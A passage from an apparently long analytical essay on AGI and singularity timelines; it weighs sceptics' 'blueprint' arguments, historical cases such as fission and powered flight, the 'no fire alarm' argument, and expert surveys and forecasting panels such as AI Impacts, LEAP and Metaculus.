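His other objection is that AGI doesn't need a perfect model. He distinguishes simulating a system, which means producing the same outputs from the same inputs, from emulating it, which also means going through the same steps. Two programs can sort a list by different methods and produce the same result. If the aim is intelligence and not a replica of the brain, a simulation is enough, and even that can be imperfect. Landgrebe and Smith demand mathematically provable reliability from a self-driving car, but human drivers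 have never met that standard.

Simon makes a similar argument about the world an intelligent system has to deal with. If people cope with hurricanes and market crashes, they do it with rough approximations, which a machine could use too. If rough approximations don't count as coping, then people don't cope either, and a machine can match them without coping. He adds that no model can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but scientists can easily simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes do. Building AGI is more like simulating a hurricane, because it means making a new intelligent system, whereas uploading a particular person's mind would be like predicting a particular hurricane.

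Simon also questions whether machines lack the complexity that Landgrebe and Smith find in brains. A neural network in training changes constantly, can get stuck in one region of its possible states, and may respond to tiny differences in a chaotic or nearly chaotic way. So even if intelligence depends on this kind of complexity, developers may already be producing it without having modelled it.

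In its strictest form, the blueprint argument depends mostly on its second step, the claim that emulation is the only way to AGI. Landgrebe and Smith reject the alternatives, including the idea that intelligence might emerge through machine evolution. *Back to Evolutionary Intelligence* (2024), a reply to their book, takes the failures of approaches based on formal logic seriously but proposes hybrid systems that evolve as a way forward.

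Language provides a partial test. Rapaport quotes the book as treating mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI. The book also argues that machines can't learn to converse as people do, because no sample of past conversations adequately represents future ones. Since the first edition came out, systems that learned from such samples have held long and useful conversations with a large part of the world's population. The argument is now much less convincing, because it would have led most readers to expect machines to fail long before reaching this point. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that full mastery requires more, and perhaps it does.

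### Limits of neural networks

In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2024) makes the more modest claim that current neural networks are a poor basis for AGI, and also expects deep learning to remain the dominant technology for decades. The first claim concerns only today's systems, so a forecast for the middle of the century depends on the second as well.

One weakness is that a network has fixed inputs and outputs, and changing them means training it again from scratch. AlphaStar, an AI that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II, could initially play only one of the game's three races and could not adapt to unfamiliar maps, which even weak human players do easily.

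This limits a game-playing program, but it matters less for a system that reads and writes text. Such a system can send commands to any software that accepts them, including software that converts unfamiliar data into a form the system can use. People also keep the same eyes and ears for life and use instruments to get around their limits. Sublime took the existence of separate AI systems for games, images and conversation as proof that none was general. Single models have since come to handle text, images and computer code together, though they still can't do everything a person can.

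Sublime also argues that repeated training can't lead to an intelligence explosion. In this kind of training, a system practises against copies of itself and learns from the results, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did. Sublime defines a quantity L for how far a system's ability extends beyond its training examples. L is negative if the system can't handle even the examples, zero if it can handle only the examples, and positive if it generalises. For a fixed architecture and a fixed problem, Sublime takes L to approach zero as the number of examples grows. Sublime therefore concludes that improvement will shrink from one round to the next and eventually stop.

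That conclusion doesn't follow, because gains that shrink towards zero lead to a ceiling only if they shrink quickly enough, and the assumptions about L leave the speed open. Suppose a system can solve one unit of problems at the start, and round *n* of training adds 1/n of the current amount. The system can solve 2 units after the first round, 3 after the second and 101 after the hundredth, with no ceiling. If the fraction instead starts at one half and halves each round, the total never gets past 2.4. L also falls to zero when the training examples already cover everything there is to learn, which would be a success.

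The argument also assumes a fixed architecture, but developers keep changing theirs. Sublime replies that every change sends them back to the first phase of training. That is expensive, but developers have many times started again with a better design, more data and more computing power. A limit on one design therefore doesn't establish a limit on a series of designs, although Sublime is right that more training guarantees nothing.

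### The abilities that Erden finds missing

Erden argues that there is "no mechanistic path" from present AI to the recursive self-improvement that a singularity requires. Such a path would need abilities that Erden thinks current systems lack.

- They can't learn continually from new experience without losing old knowledge.
- They act on what rewards have taught them and do not deliberate about goals with an internal model of the world.
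- They have difficulty seeking out information on the basis of what they are uncertain about.
- They can't quickly reuse skills and knowledge they already have as parts of more complex ones.

Erden, who is not a sceptic about the singularity, proposes a new design for learning systems based partly on how organisms develop. In one well-known experiment, a small change in where a single gene was active made eye-like structures grow on a fruit fly's wings. The fly did not have to evolve a new eye, because its existing instructions for making one ran in a new place. Erden wants AI systems to store what they learn in similar self-contained modules, so that they can combine and reuse old skills without damaging them, and cites early work with promising results. Erden thinks the outline of a plan is already in sight, which limits how far the article can be used to support the third step of the blueprint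 argument.

Continual learning is the most important item on the list, and it is a real difficulty. If a network learns one task and then trains only on a second, gradient descent adjusts its connections to suit the second without protecting the settings the first depended on, so performance on the first drops sharply. The network has room for both tasks, since it can do both if it learns them together or if its trainers mix old examples into the new training, a remedy called replay. Erden regards replay as a way to dodge the problem, because a system that keeps learning would have to store and revisit more and more of its past.

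How serious that is depends on how much the system replays. Suppose its experience comes in 100 equal batches. If it replays everything whenever a new batch arrives, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 batches, about fifty times as many as if it studied each batch once. If it replays only a sample of old material a tenth the size of a batch, it processes about 110. The extra processing is then small, but a sample of that size has to represent an ever longer past, and rare skills may fade. Erden makes this complaint too, and arithmetic alone can't resolve it.

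Erden's statement that contemporary methods are "completely incapable" of integrating new knowledge is too strong, though. Developers routinely give trained language models further training, for example to follow instructions or write better code. The model may lose some abilities in the process, but not all of them. Erden's evidence fits a network that switches abruptly from one task to another much better than it fits this practice.

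AI agents also learn without changing the connections in their networks. An agent can work from a long record of what it has done, and it can save notes, test results and code for itself or other agents to use later. Erden doesn't count adapting to the text in front of a model as learning, because it changes nothing permanently inside the network. That is a reasonable use of the word, but scientists also keep much of what they know in notebooks and libraries. Some skills are hard to put into words, though, and an agent has to find and reread its notes before it can use them. A system that could absorb a year of experience as a person does would still have a large advantage.

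The larger problem with Erden's argument is that a singularity doesn't require any single system to keep learning forever. In the singularity Good imagined, machines build better machines. A successor can train on everything its predecessor trained on, along with everything learned since, and networks don't forget old material when they are trained on it alongside the new. AI companies already work this way and release better models every few months. Retraining takes time and a lot of money, so continual learning would probably make each round faster, but Erden gives no reason why the process couldn't work without it.

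The rest of the list is harder to defend in 2026. Systems that write out a plan, carry it out and revise it when a test fails do at least some of what Erden means by deliberation. Even AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at Go in 2016, combined a neural network with a search through possible future moves, as Sublime describes. Coding agents seek information when they run a test to find out why a program fails, and reuse earlier work when they call functions that they or other agents have written. The mathematical proofs that AI systems found in 2026 were not in anyone's training set. Erden had argued that no model can learn from data missing from its training set, and saw this as a barrier to AI that expands knowledge.

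Erden could reply that these systems rely on tools and written text and still lack the structured inner knowledge that the article calls for. That may well be true, but Erden would then have to explain why self-improvement needs that inner structure when systems can get similar results with tools and text.

### Which version survives

The argument depends on using "blueprint" in two senses, because neither sense makes both the second and third steps convincing. If the word means a plan of the finished mind, the third step is very plausible but the second is false, because developers already build capable systems without such a plan. If it means a recipe for a process that produces a mind, the second step is true but the third is doubtful, because developers do have a recipe and nobody knows whether it is good enough.

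A weaker version of the argument is sound. Nobody can work out from a training recipe what systems several generations from now will be able to do, or when they could improve their successors without human help. Forecasters can extend trends, but they have no theory for predicting how long the trends will last. So nobody should be very confident in a particular date for a singularity, or in the claim that there will be none by 2050.

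Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy similarly concede to sceptics that there may be no obvious way from current AI to AGI, but reply that people need all the available time to develop safety measures. This argument is about what to do, and it works equally well for someone who accepts the weaker version.

The different versions would need different evidence to refute them.

| Claim | What its defenders would have to accept as refuting it |
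|---|---|
| Human-level software needs a prior science of the brain, a copy of a brain, or a breakthrough that AI research is far from making (Allen and Greaves) | Human-level AI before 2045 |
| AGI is mathematically impossible (Landgrebe and Smith) | A machine that copes with the everyday world as well as a person, whatever method produced it |
| Neural networks are a poor basis for AGI (Sublime) | A system based on neural networks that takes up unfamiliar kinds of work about as readily as people do |
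| No path leads from present AI to recursive improvement (Erden) | Several generations of AI systems that each do most of the work on a better successor, with no new kind of learning |
| Nobody knows enough to date a singularity | Forecasts, made years ahead from a stated theory, of what AI systems will be able to do, which then turn out to be right again and again |

The first four refutations would probably come too late to serve as warnings, since by then AGI or a takeoff would be close or already here. Erden's is the most useful of them, because outsiders could watch AI systems do a growing share of the work on their successors over several generations. Defenders of the argument could escape any of these tests by adding another missing ability to the list each time a machine acquires one. To prevent that, they would have to say in advance which abilities matter, as Erden has done.

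## Whether past breakthroughs were foreseen

The blueprint argument is that a technology won't arrive soon if nobody yet knows how to build it. People have made the same inference about other technologies, and in some cases the outcome is now known. In the two most common examples, atomic power and powered flight, leading experts were pessimistic only a few years before success. With fusion power and early AI, experts were too optimistic about how soon success would come.

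### Atomic power

Scientists knew from about 1903 that atoms hold enormous amounts of energy, but nobody then had a way to release it on purpose. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces almost four decades of speculation about how to do so. The chemist Frederick Soddy warned in 1903 that the earth might be a storehouse of explosives waiting for a detonator, and H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs into a novel by 1914.

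In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, said that anyone who thought people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. He had good reason to say so. The year before, two physicists in his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than the reactions released. Korinek (2024) writes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that Rutherford dismissed the idea that anyone could *ever* harness nuclear power, which omits his qualification. Rutherford did expect that splitting nuclei would continue to take more energy than it released, but his public claim was only about the means and knowledge of the time, and it was true.

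*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* recounts how the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a way round the problem that same month while crossing a London street. Neutrons, discovered in 1932, have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If a nucleus hit by one neutron released two, those could split two more nuclei, then four, then eight. Eighty doublings would be enough to split every atom in about half a kilogram of uranium.

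Szilard had a mechanism for a nuclear chain reaction but knew of no element that would sustain one. He gave up after searching for five years. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent, just as chemists in Berlin were finding that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron. He heard the news in January and cancelled the withdrawal.

Others could have found fission earlier. According to a recollection published by the Nuclear Museum, the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi had bombarded uranium years before, but a thin sheet over the sample happened to stop the fragments. Paul Scherrer in Zurich detected fragments from thorium but decided his Geiger counter was faulty. Because the discovery depended on such accidents, nobody could have forecast its date.

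When Fermi first heard talk of a chain reaction in 1939, he said "Nuts!" He then explained that he meant a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent. Things with a 10 percent chance do happen, though people often tell this as a story about an expert who was badly wrong. Fermi had also thought of the possibility himself and was soon running experiments on it. By March 1939 he and Szilard had separately shown that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard's calculations in July pointed to graphite as the material to slow them down, and Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942.

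An outsider could have read much of this in the journals. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris reported the neutrons in *Nature* in March 1939, and the American results came out in April. Even so, Badash and colleagues found that most nuclear physicists that year thought applications were too distant to examine carefully, and that if anyone built a weapon, it would be the next generation. The first bomb was built six years later. Their misjudgment is better evidence of expert error than Fermi's 10 percent, and they made it after the mechanism was public. But they could not have known how much money a war would bring. The American bomb project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

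### Powered flight

Wilbur Wright admitted in a 1908 speech that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903. His exact words are uncertain, since he was recalling a private remark seven years later, and Time quotes him as saying a thousand years. He had reason to be pessimistic. *The Wright Brothers Aeroplane* (Wright and Wright, 1908) describes a glider that lifted far less in 1901 than the published tables of air pressure predicted, which led the brothers to doubt all the data that earlier designers had used.

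So they made their own measurements. They built two testing machines, tabulated the pressure on nearly fifty wing shapes at many angles, and designed a new glider, which made nearly a thousand flights in September and October 1902. By then they believed they had the reliable wing figures and the way to keep balance in wind that a powered machine needed. They still had to work out a theory of propellers, which took months. The first powered flight, on 17 December 1903, lasted twelve seconds.

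The Wrights' gliding was the best sign available to outsiders. Their glides reached over 300 feet in 1901 and over 600 feet in 1902, and the engineer Octave Chanute, who visited their camp, told them in 1901 that they were already ahead of everyone before them. Introducing the lecture printed as Wright (1901), *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Chanute said that those who looked into flight soon decided the main obstacle was the lack of a light enough motor. But balance was the harder problem, and the Wrights' motor turned out to be more powerful than they had planned for.

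General enthusiasm was a misleading sign of when powered flight would come. The years from 1885 to 1900 were full of activity and hope, but they ended with abandoned projects and the deaths of two leading glider pilots. The public then came to think flying machines were as impossible as perpetual motion, shortly before the first powered flight succeeded.

Many people did not notice the Wright brothers' first flights even after they had happened. Five people besides the brothers saw them. Reporters came to see the machine in 1904, watched it fail twice because of engine trouble, and lost interest. Air & Space's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird* quotes Orville as saying that scarcely anyone believed in flight before seeing it, and most people could not see it until 1908.

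### Breakthroughs that were late

Physicists knew the mechanism of fusion, which joins light nuclei, long before they knew that of fission, which splits heavy ones. In 1920 the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington pointed out that four hydrogen atoms weigh 4.032 units, while the helium atom they could form weighs 4. The missing 0.8 percent becomes energy, and Eddington suggested that this energy keeps the stars hot. Two years later the chemist Francis Aston calculated that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back.

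In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. The hydrogen bomb had already shown that fusion could release energy on earth. But it took until 2022 for a laboratory to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the target. Those lasers drew far more energy from the grid than the reaction released, and no fusion power station supplies electricity today.

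Understanding how a technology would work is not enough to predict when it will arrive. Fission went from discovery to a working reactor in four years, partly because ordinary uranium and graphite will sustain a reaction at room temperature if there is enough of both and they are pure enough. A fusion reactor has to hold fuel at many millions of degrees, and each improvement in confining the fuel has revealed new ways for it to escape.

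The pioneers of AI were too optimistic. Herbert Simon, who had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Simon was as close to the leading edge of his field as Fermi or the Wrights were to theirs, and he thought he had the right method. Insiders can wrongly believe they know how to achieve a breakthrough, just as they can be too pessimistic shortly before one.

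### The argument that there will be no alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) uses the examples of Fermi and the Wrights to argue that no sign will bring people to agree that AGI is close. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks they were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

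For AGI he expects smoke but no alarm. His main reasons are these:

- "I don't see how to do it" feels the same to an expert two years before a breakthrough as it does fifty years before.
- The date depends on what the best-informed project knows, and most experts are not in that project.
- Experts judge the difficulty by today's tools, although a student can often do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years earlier.
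- The first impressive feats that machines achieve tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated, as with chess, so someone can always say that the task was easier than it looked.

He also tested experts at a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said AI would not reach 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are sentence puzzles that need common sense. Scores were then at 50 to 60 percent and soon rose to about 70, so the forecast had not yet been proved wrong when he wrote. The silence is better evidence for his view than the answers are, because a person who can rule out AGI for decades should find it easy to rule out something much smaller for two years.

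A commenter on the essay compares waiting for a breakthrough to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the average wait is twenty more rolls, yet the chance of a 1 in the next five is 23 percent. An average forecast of "decades away" should therefore never have reassured anyone much. But earlier rolls of a die don't affect later ones, whereas the Wrights' gliders and the neutron experiments of 1939 were real steps that should have shortened an informed person's forecast. Yudkowsky accepts this for insiders. He says that Fermi, three months before building a reactor, no longer thought one was far off.

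Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that alarms work as Yudkowsky describes, even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a person surrounded by calm actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. She thinks groups usually start to take a danger seriously through accumulating evidence, argument, and a few people willing to risk embarrassment early. In her view, fear of looking silly slows this down but doesn't stop it. A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, the LessWrong copy of her essay, replies that if alarms are rare, that is the problem, because nobody has paid to set one up.

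Events since 2017 support Yudkowsky on the lack of agreement about whether AGI is near. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving as feats that people once expected to signal AGI. Machines have now managed all of them, but there is still no consensus that AGI is imminent. Grace seems right that concern would grow anyway. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has proposed "canaries", achievements that would warn of AGI, but a commenter on *New article from Oren Etzioni* points out that they help only if they come long enough before it.

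Signs of a takeoff can still be informative. A sign that is three times as likely to appear when a takeoff is near as when it is not should triple an observer's odds that one is near, whether or not other people agree. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest as a warning to people who plan to wait for consensus.

### How often progress jumps

If technologies often leap far ahead of their past trends, watching trends gives little warning. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) tried to measure how often this happens. The researchers collected about ninety suggested examples from friends, social media, a public bounty and image searches for graphs showing abrupt changes. They found data for 38 trends, including ship size, bridge length and the power of explosives.

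The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in 5 years, which counts as a jump of 95 years. They called a jump of at least 100 years large, and called it robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke from an established trend.

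| What AI Impacts counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Jumps of ten years or more | 88, in 20 of the 38 trends |
| Large jumps | 39, in 15 trends |
| Large and robust jumps | 14, in 12 trends, from 10 events |
| Average rate of large, robust jumps | about 0.1% per trend per year |
| Share of all progress that came from them | about 14% |

At 0.1 percent a year, a given trend has about a 2.4 percent chance of such a jump between 2026 and 2050. The last row of the table suggests that the chance is higher for AI. If jumps depend on how much progress is made rather than how much time passes, they will happen more often in a field that moves quickly.

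Some of the ten events were foreseeable. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean. Rockets were improving faster than planes, and anyone following both trends could have predicted that the speed record for delivering a weapon across the Atlantic would leap once rockets could fly that far. The trend in explosives, by contrast, gave no warning of nuclear weapons. Chemical explosives had improved about fourfold in a thousand years when new physics made explosives thousands of times more powerful, a jump equal to around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Readers of physics journals did have six years' warning.

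The size of a jump also depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which fitted the earlier data better. The hyperbolic trend also implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, but by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for forty years.

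A breakthrough can happen without a sudden jump in measured performance. The Wrights' 1903 airplane was no faster than the ocean liners of a few years later and could not have crossed a lake, and aircraft did not break the Atlantic speed record until 1919. In AI, the researchers found no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress in chess ratings from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when a neural network won the 2012 contest. That network changed the direction of the field, but its score was only a few years ahead of a short trend. Smooth progress on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that nothing important has happened.

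### Which stories people remember

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* states that the sample is heavily biased towards jumps because the researchers were looking for them. About a third of their trends contain a large, robust jump, but given this bias, that share is better read as a rough upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate check of 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have big jumps. The author guesses that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would lower the share to 8 percent, and a commenter thinks even that may be too high.

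The famous anecdotes have the same problem, and we also don't know how many similar predictions have been forgotten. People repeat Wilbur Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away because he flew two years later. Nobody collects the predictions of engineers who said "fifty years" and were right, and Yudkowsky notes that people also said it of flight when flight really was decades away. Simon's promises are famous because they were too optimistic, and it would be easy to find many more examples of either error.

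The strength of experts' lack of a plan as evidence against imminent success depends on how often they lack one when success is near, compared with when it is far off. Nobody has counted how often each happens. Suppose experts lack a plan in 60 percent of cases five years before success and in 95 percent of cases when success is further away. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.63, and learning that they lack a plan would lower a 10 percent chance of success within five years to between 6 and 7 percent.

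The lack of a workable plan should be weaker evidence over a longer period. Nobody had a workable plan for a powered aeroplane in 1879 or for a nuclear reactor in 1918, 24 years before each first worked. Plans that early are rare whether or not success follows, so the lack of one in 2026 is very weak evidence about whether a singularity will happen by 2050.

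## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

Experts can estimate how likely AGI is by a given year even if they have no plan for building it. Armstrong and Sotala studied predictions that people had volunteered. Since 2012, researchers have also put the same questions to large groups of experts, including many who would never have volunteered a date.

### Surveys of AI researchers

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013. The 170 who replied came from a conference on the philosophy of AI, two conferences on AGI, the Greek AI association and a list of the 100 most cited AI authors. To avoid loaded terms, Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance of existing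 by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The average date for a 50% chance was 2081, much later than the median, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers pull an average up.

The sample was lopsided. About 65% of the people from the AGI conferences replied, compared with 10% of the Greek association, and *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts. But those 29 gave a median estimate of 2050, just ten years later than the AGI group's, so a better sample might not have changed the result much.

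Müller and Bostrom also asked which kinds of research would contribute most. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%, while 40% of respondents chose neural networks and 33% chose methods that were still completely unknown. These choices had no relevant correlation with the dates people gave. If experts found the blueprint argument persuasive, those who thought important methods were still missing should have expected machine intelligence later. However, a modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 170.

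AI Impacts has run a larger series of surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, all of whom had recently published in leading AI venues. The surveys kept the term "high-level machine intelligence" but defined it much more strictly, requiring unaided machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers.

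Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. In the 2023 survey, the average curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, which had put it at 2060, although it had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. For the full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the 50% date was 2116, compared with 2164 in the 2022 survey.

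AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and Grace wrote in *FAQ* in October 2025 that its results were coming soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, still treats the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

### LEAP and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since the summer of 2025. Every month it surveys AI scientists, economists and people from industry and policy research. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions.

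The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AGI will arrive from the eighth survey wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The question defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

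Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying the probability for each date by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% only in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier date of 2047.

The panelists were forecasting their own agreement as well as the arrival of AGI, because the question was when more than half of them would accept that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 and ten years of argument about it should answer 2050. If Yudkowsky is right that experts will find it hard to agree even when AGI is close, the LEAP date could be well after AGI arrives.

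Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts and build a track record, give much earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 they gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. By April the median was 2032, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). Accounts of the 2020 median range from 2062 to about 2070, so the median has moved at least thirty years earlier.

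The Metaculus definition has four conditions. 80,000 Hours considers it too strict because it requires general robotic abilities, and too lax because a system could meet it without being able to pursue long projects or have new scientific insights.

### How wording moves the date

| Forecast | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Machines can do most jobs as well as a typical person | 2040 |
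| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, April 2026 | One system meets four conditions, including robotics | 2032 |

The AI Impacts date for machines doing every occupation is 69 years later than the date for machines doing every task better than people. The two dates should be nearly the same, and the one for occupations shouldn't be later, because machines that do every task better than people can presumably do every occupation. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years.

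Sarma and colleagues say that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment, but the question told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". (Language models drafted most of the RAND review, and people directed and checked it.) Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest in the preprint of their study that some respondents may have misread the question in the same way. They also wonder whether thinking through particular jobs changed people's expectations. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. The category they named most often was computer and mathematical work, which is harder to defend now that AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

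Even with the same definition, the wording of the question can change the forecast dates greatly. The researchers asked half the respondents for the years in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for the chance after fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% date was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the researchers gave them equal weight. The headline date of 2047 therefore combines forecasts of about 2040 and about 2057.

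AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of a single year. Pooling the questions about tasks and occupations gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A range is less misleading, but pooling hides the contradiction between the answers without resolving it.

LEAP has also had a wording problem. It asked panelists what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each of three scenarios best matched what had happened. The institute then reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that a scenario can be the best match without coming true, and the institute agreed to correct its report. The commenter also doubted that the answers were probabilities, since a panelist who answered 30% could be nearly certain that 30% of the panel would pick that scenario.

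### What experts say about an intelligence explosion

AGI might arrive without setting off an intelligence explosion, so a forecast date for AGI can't be used as the date of a singularity. Müller and Bostrom asked experts how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence. The median answers were 10% and 75%. The most cited authors gave lower estimates of 5% and 50%.

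AI Impacts asked its respondents to judge the explosion argument, which is that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2016, half the respondents thought the argument unlikely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about even odds and 29% thought it likely, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was about even odds.

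Respondents were more cautious about speed. In 2023 the median answer was a 20% chance that global technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty years. Multiplying the 20% by the 50% chance of such machines by 2047 gives about a 10% chance of a dramatic speed-up by 2049. The implied chance is somewhat higher, because machines that arrived before 2047 would have more than two years to produce one. Multiplying group answers is crude, but it shows that a person can accept the 2047 date and still think a singularity by 2050 improbable, though these researchers as a group don't rule one out.

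*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Most expected AI agents to develop gradually from assistants into autonomous AI developers, but they disagreed about what would follow. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks of AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable coding and research systems for their own use, which would make an intelligence explosion harder for outsiders to foresee just as it became more likely. The interviewees were not a random sample, so these proportions can't be generalized to the whole field.

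### How accurate forecasters have been

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but some of the same forecasters have answered questions that events have since settled. In a LEAP survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in a hard coding test, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems at the time, so this was a rise from one solved problem to five. But a September 2025 paper from the institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY.

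In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked experts to forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to the forecast for the end of the year.

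Forecasts about mathematics have varied widely. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave AI even odds of solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a chance of 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

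Some short-range forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a group's median forecasts with results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were too low by about 13 points on simple computer tasks and by 20 points on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the same group underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

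Researchers have also sometimes been too optimistic. Grace and colleagues could compare 18 tasks across all three AI Impacts surveys, and for 15 of them, respondents to the newer surveys gave later dates than respondents did in 2016. But most errors in the scored forecasts since 2025 have been underestimates. That is a reason to move the panels' AGI dates somewhat earlier, though nobody knows by how much. Developers aim directly at benchmarks, so a forecaster could underestimate benchmark scores and still be right about when AGI will arrive.

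### What a shift in the median is worth

Sarma and colleagues rate the general shift towards earlier dates as a highly robust signal and any specific date as a weak one. They use "robust" to mean consistent across methods rather than accurate. Their main reason is that expert surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power, which they call independent methods, have all moved in the same direction. But they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

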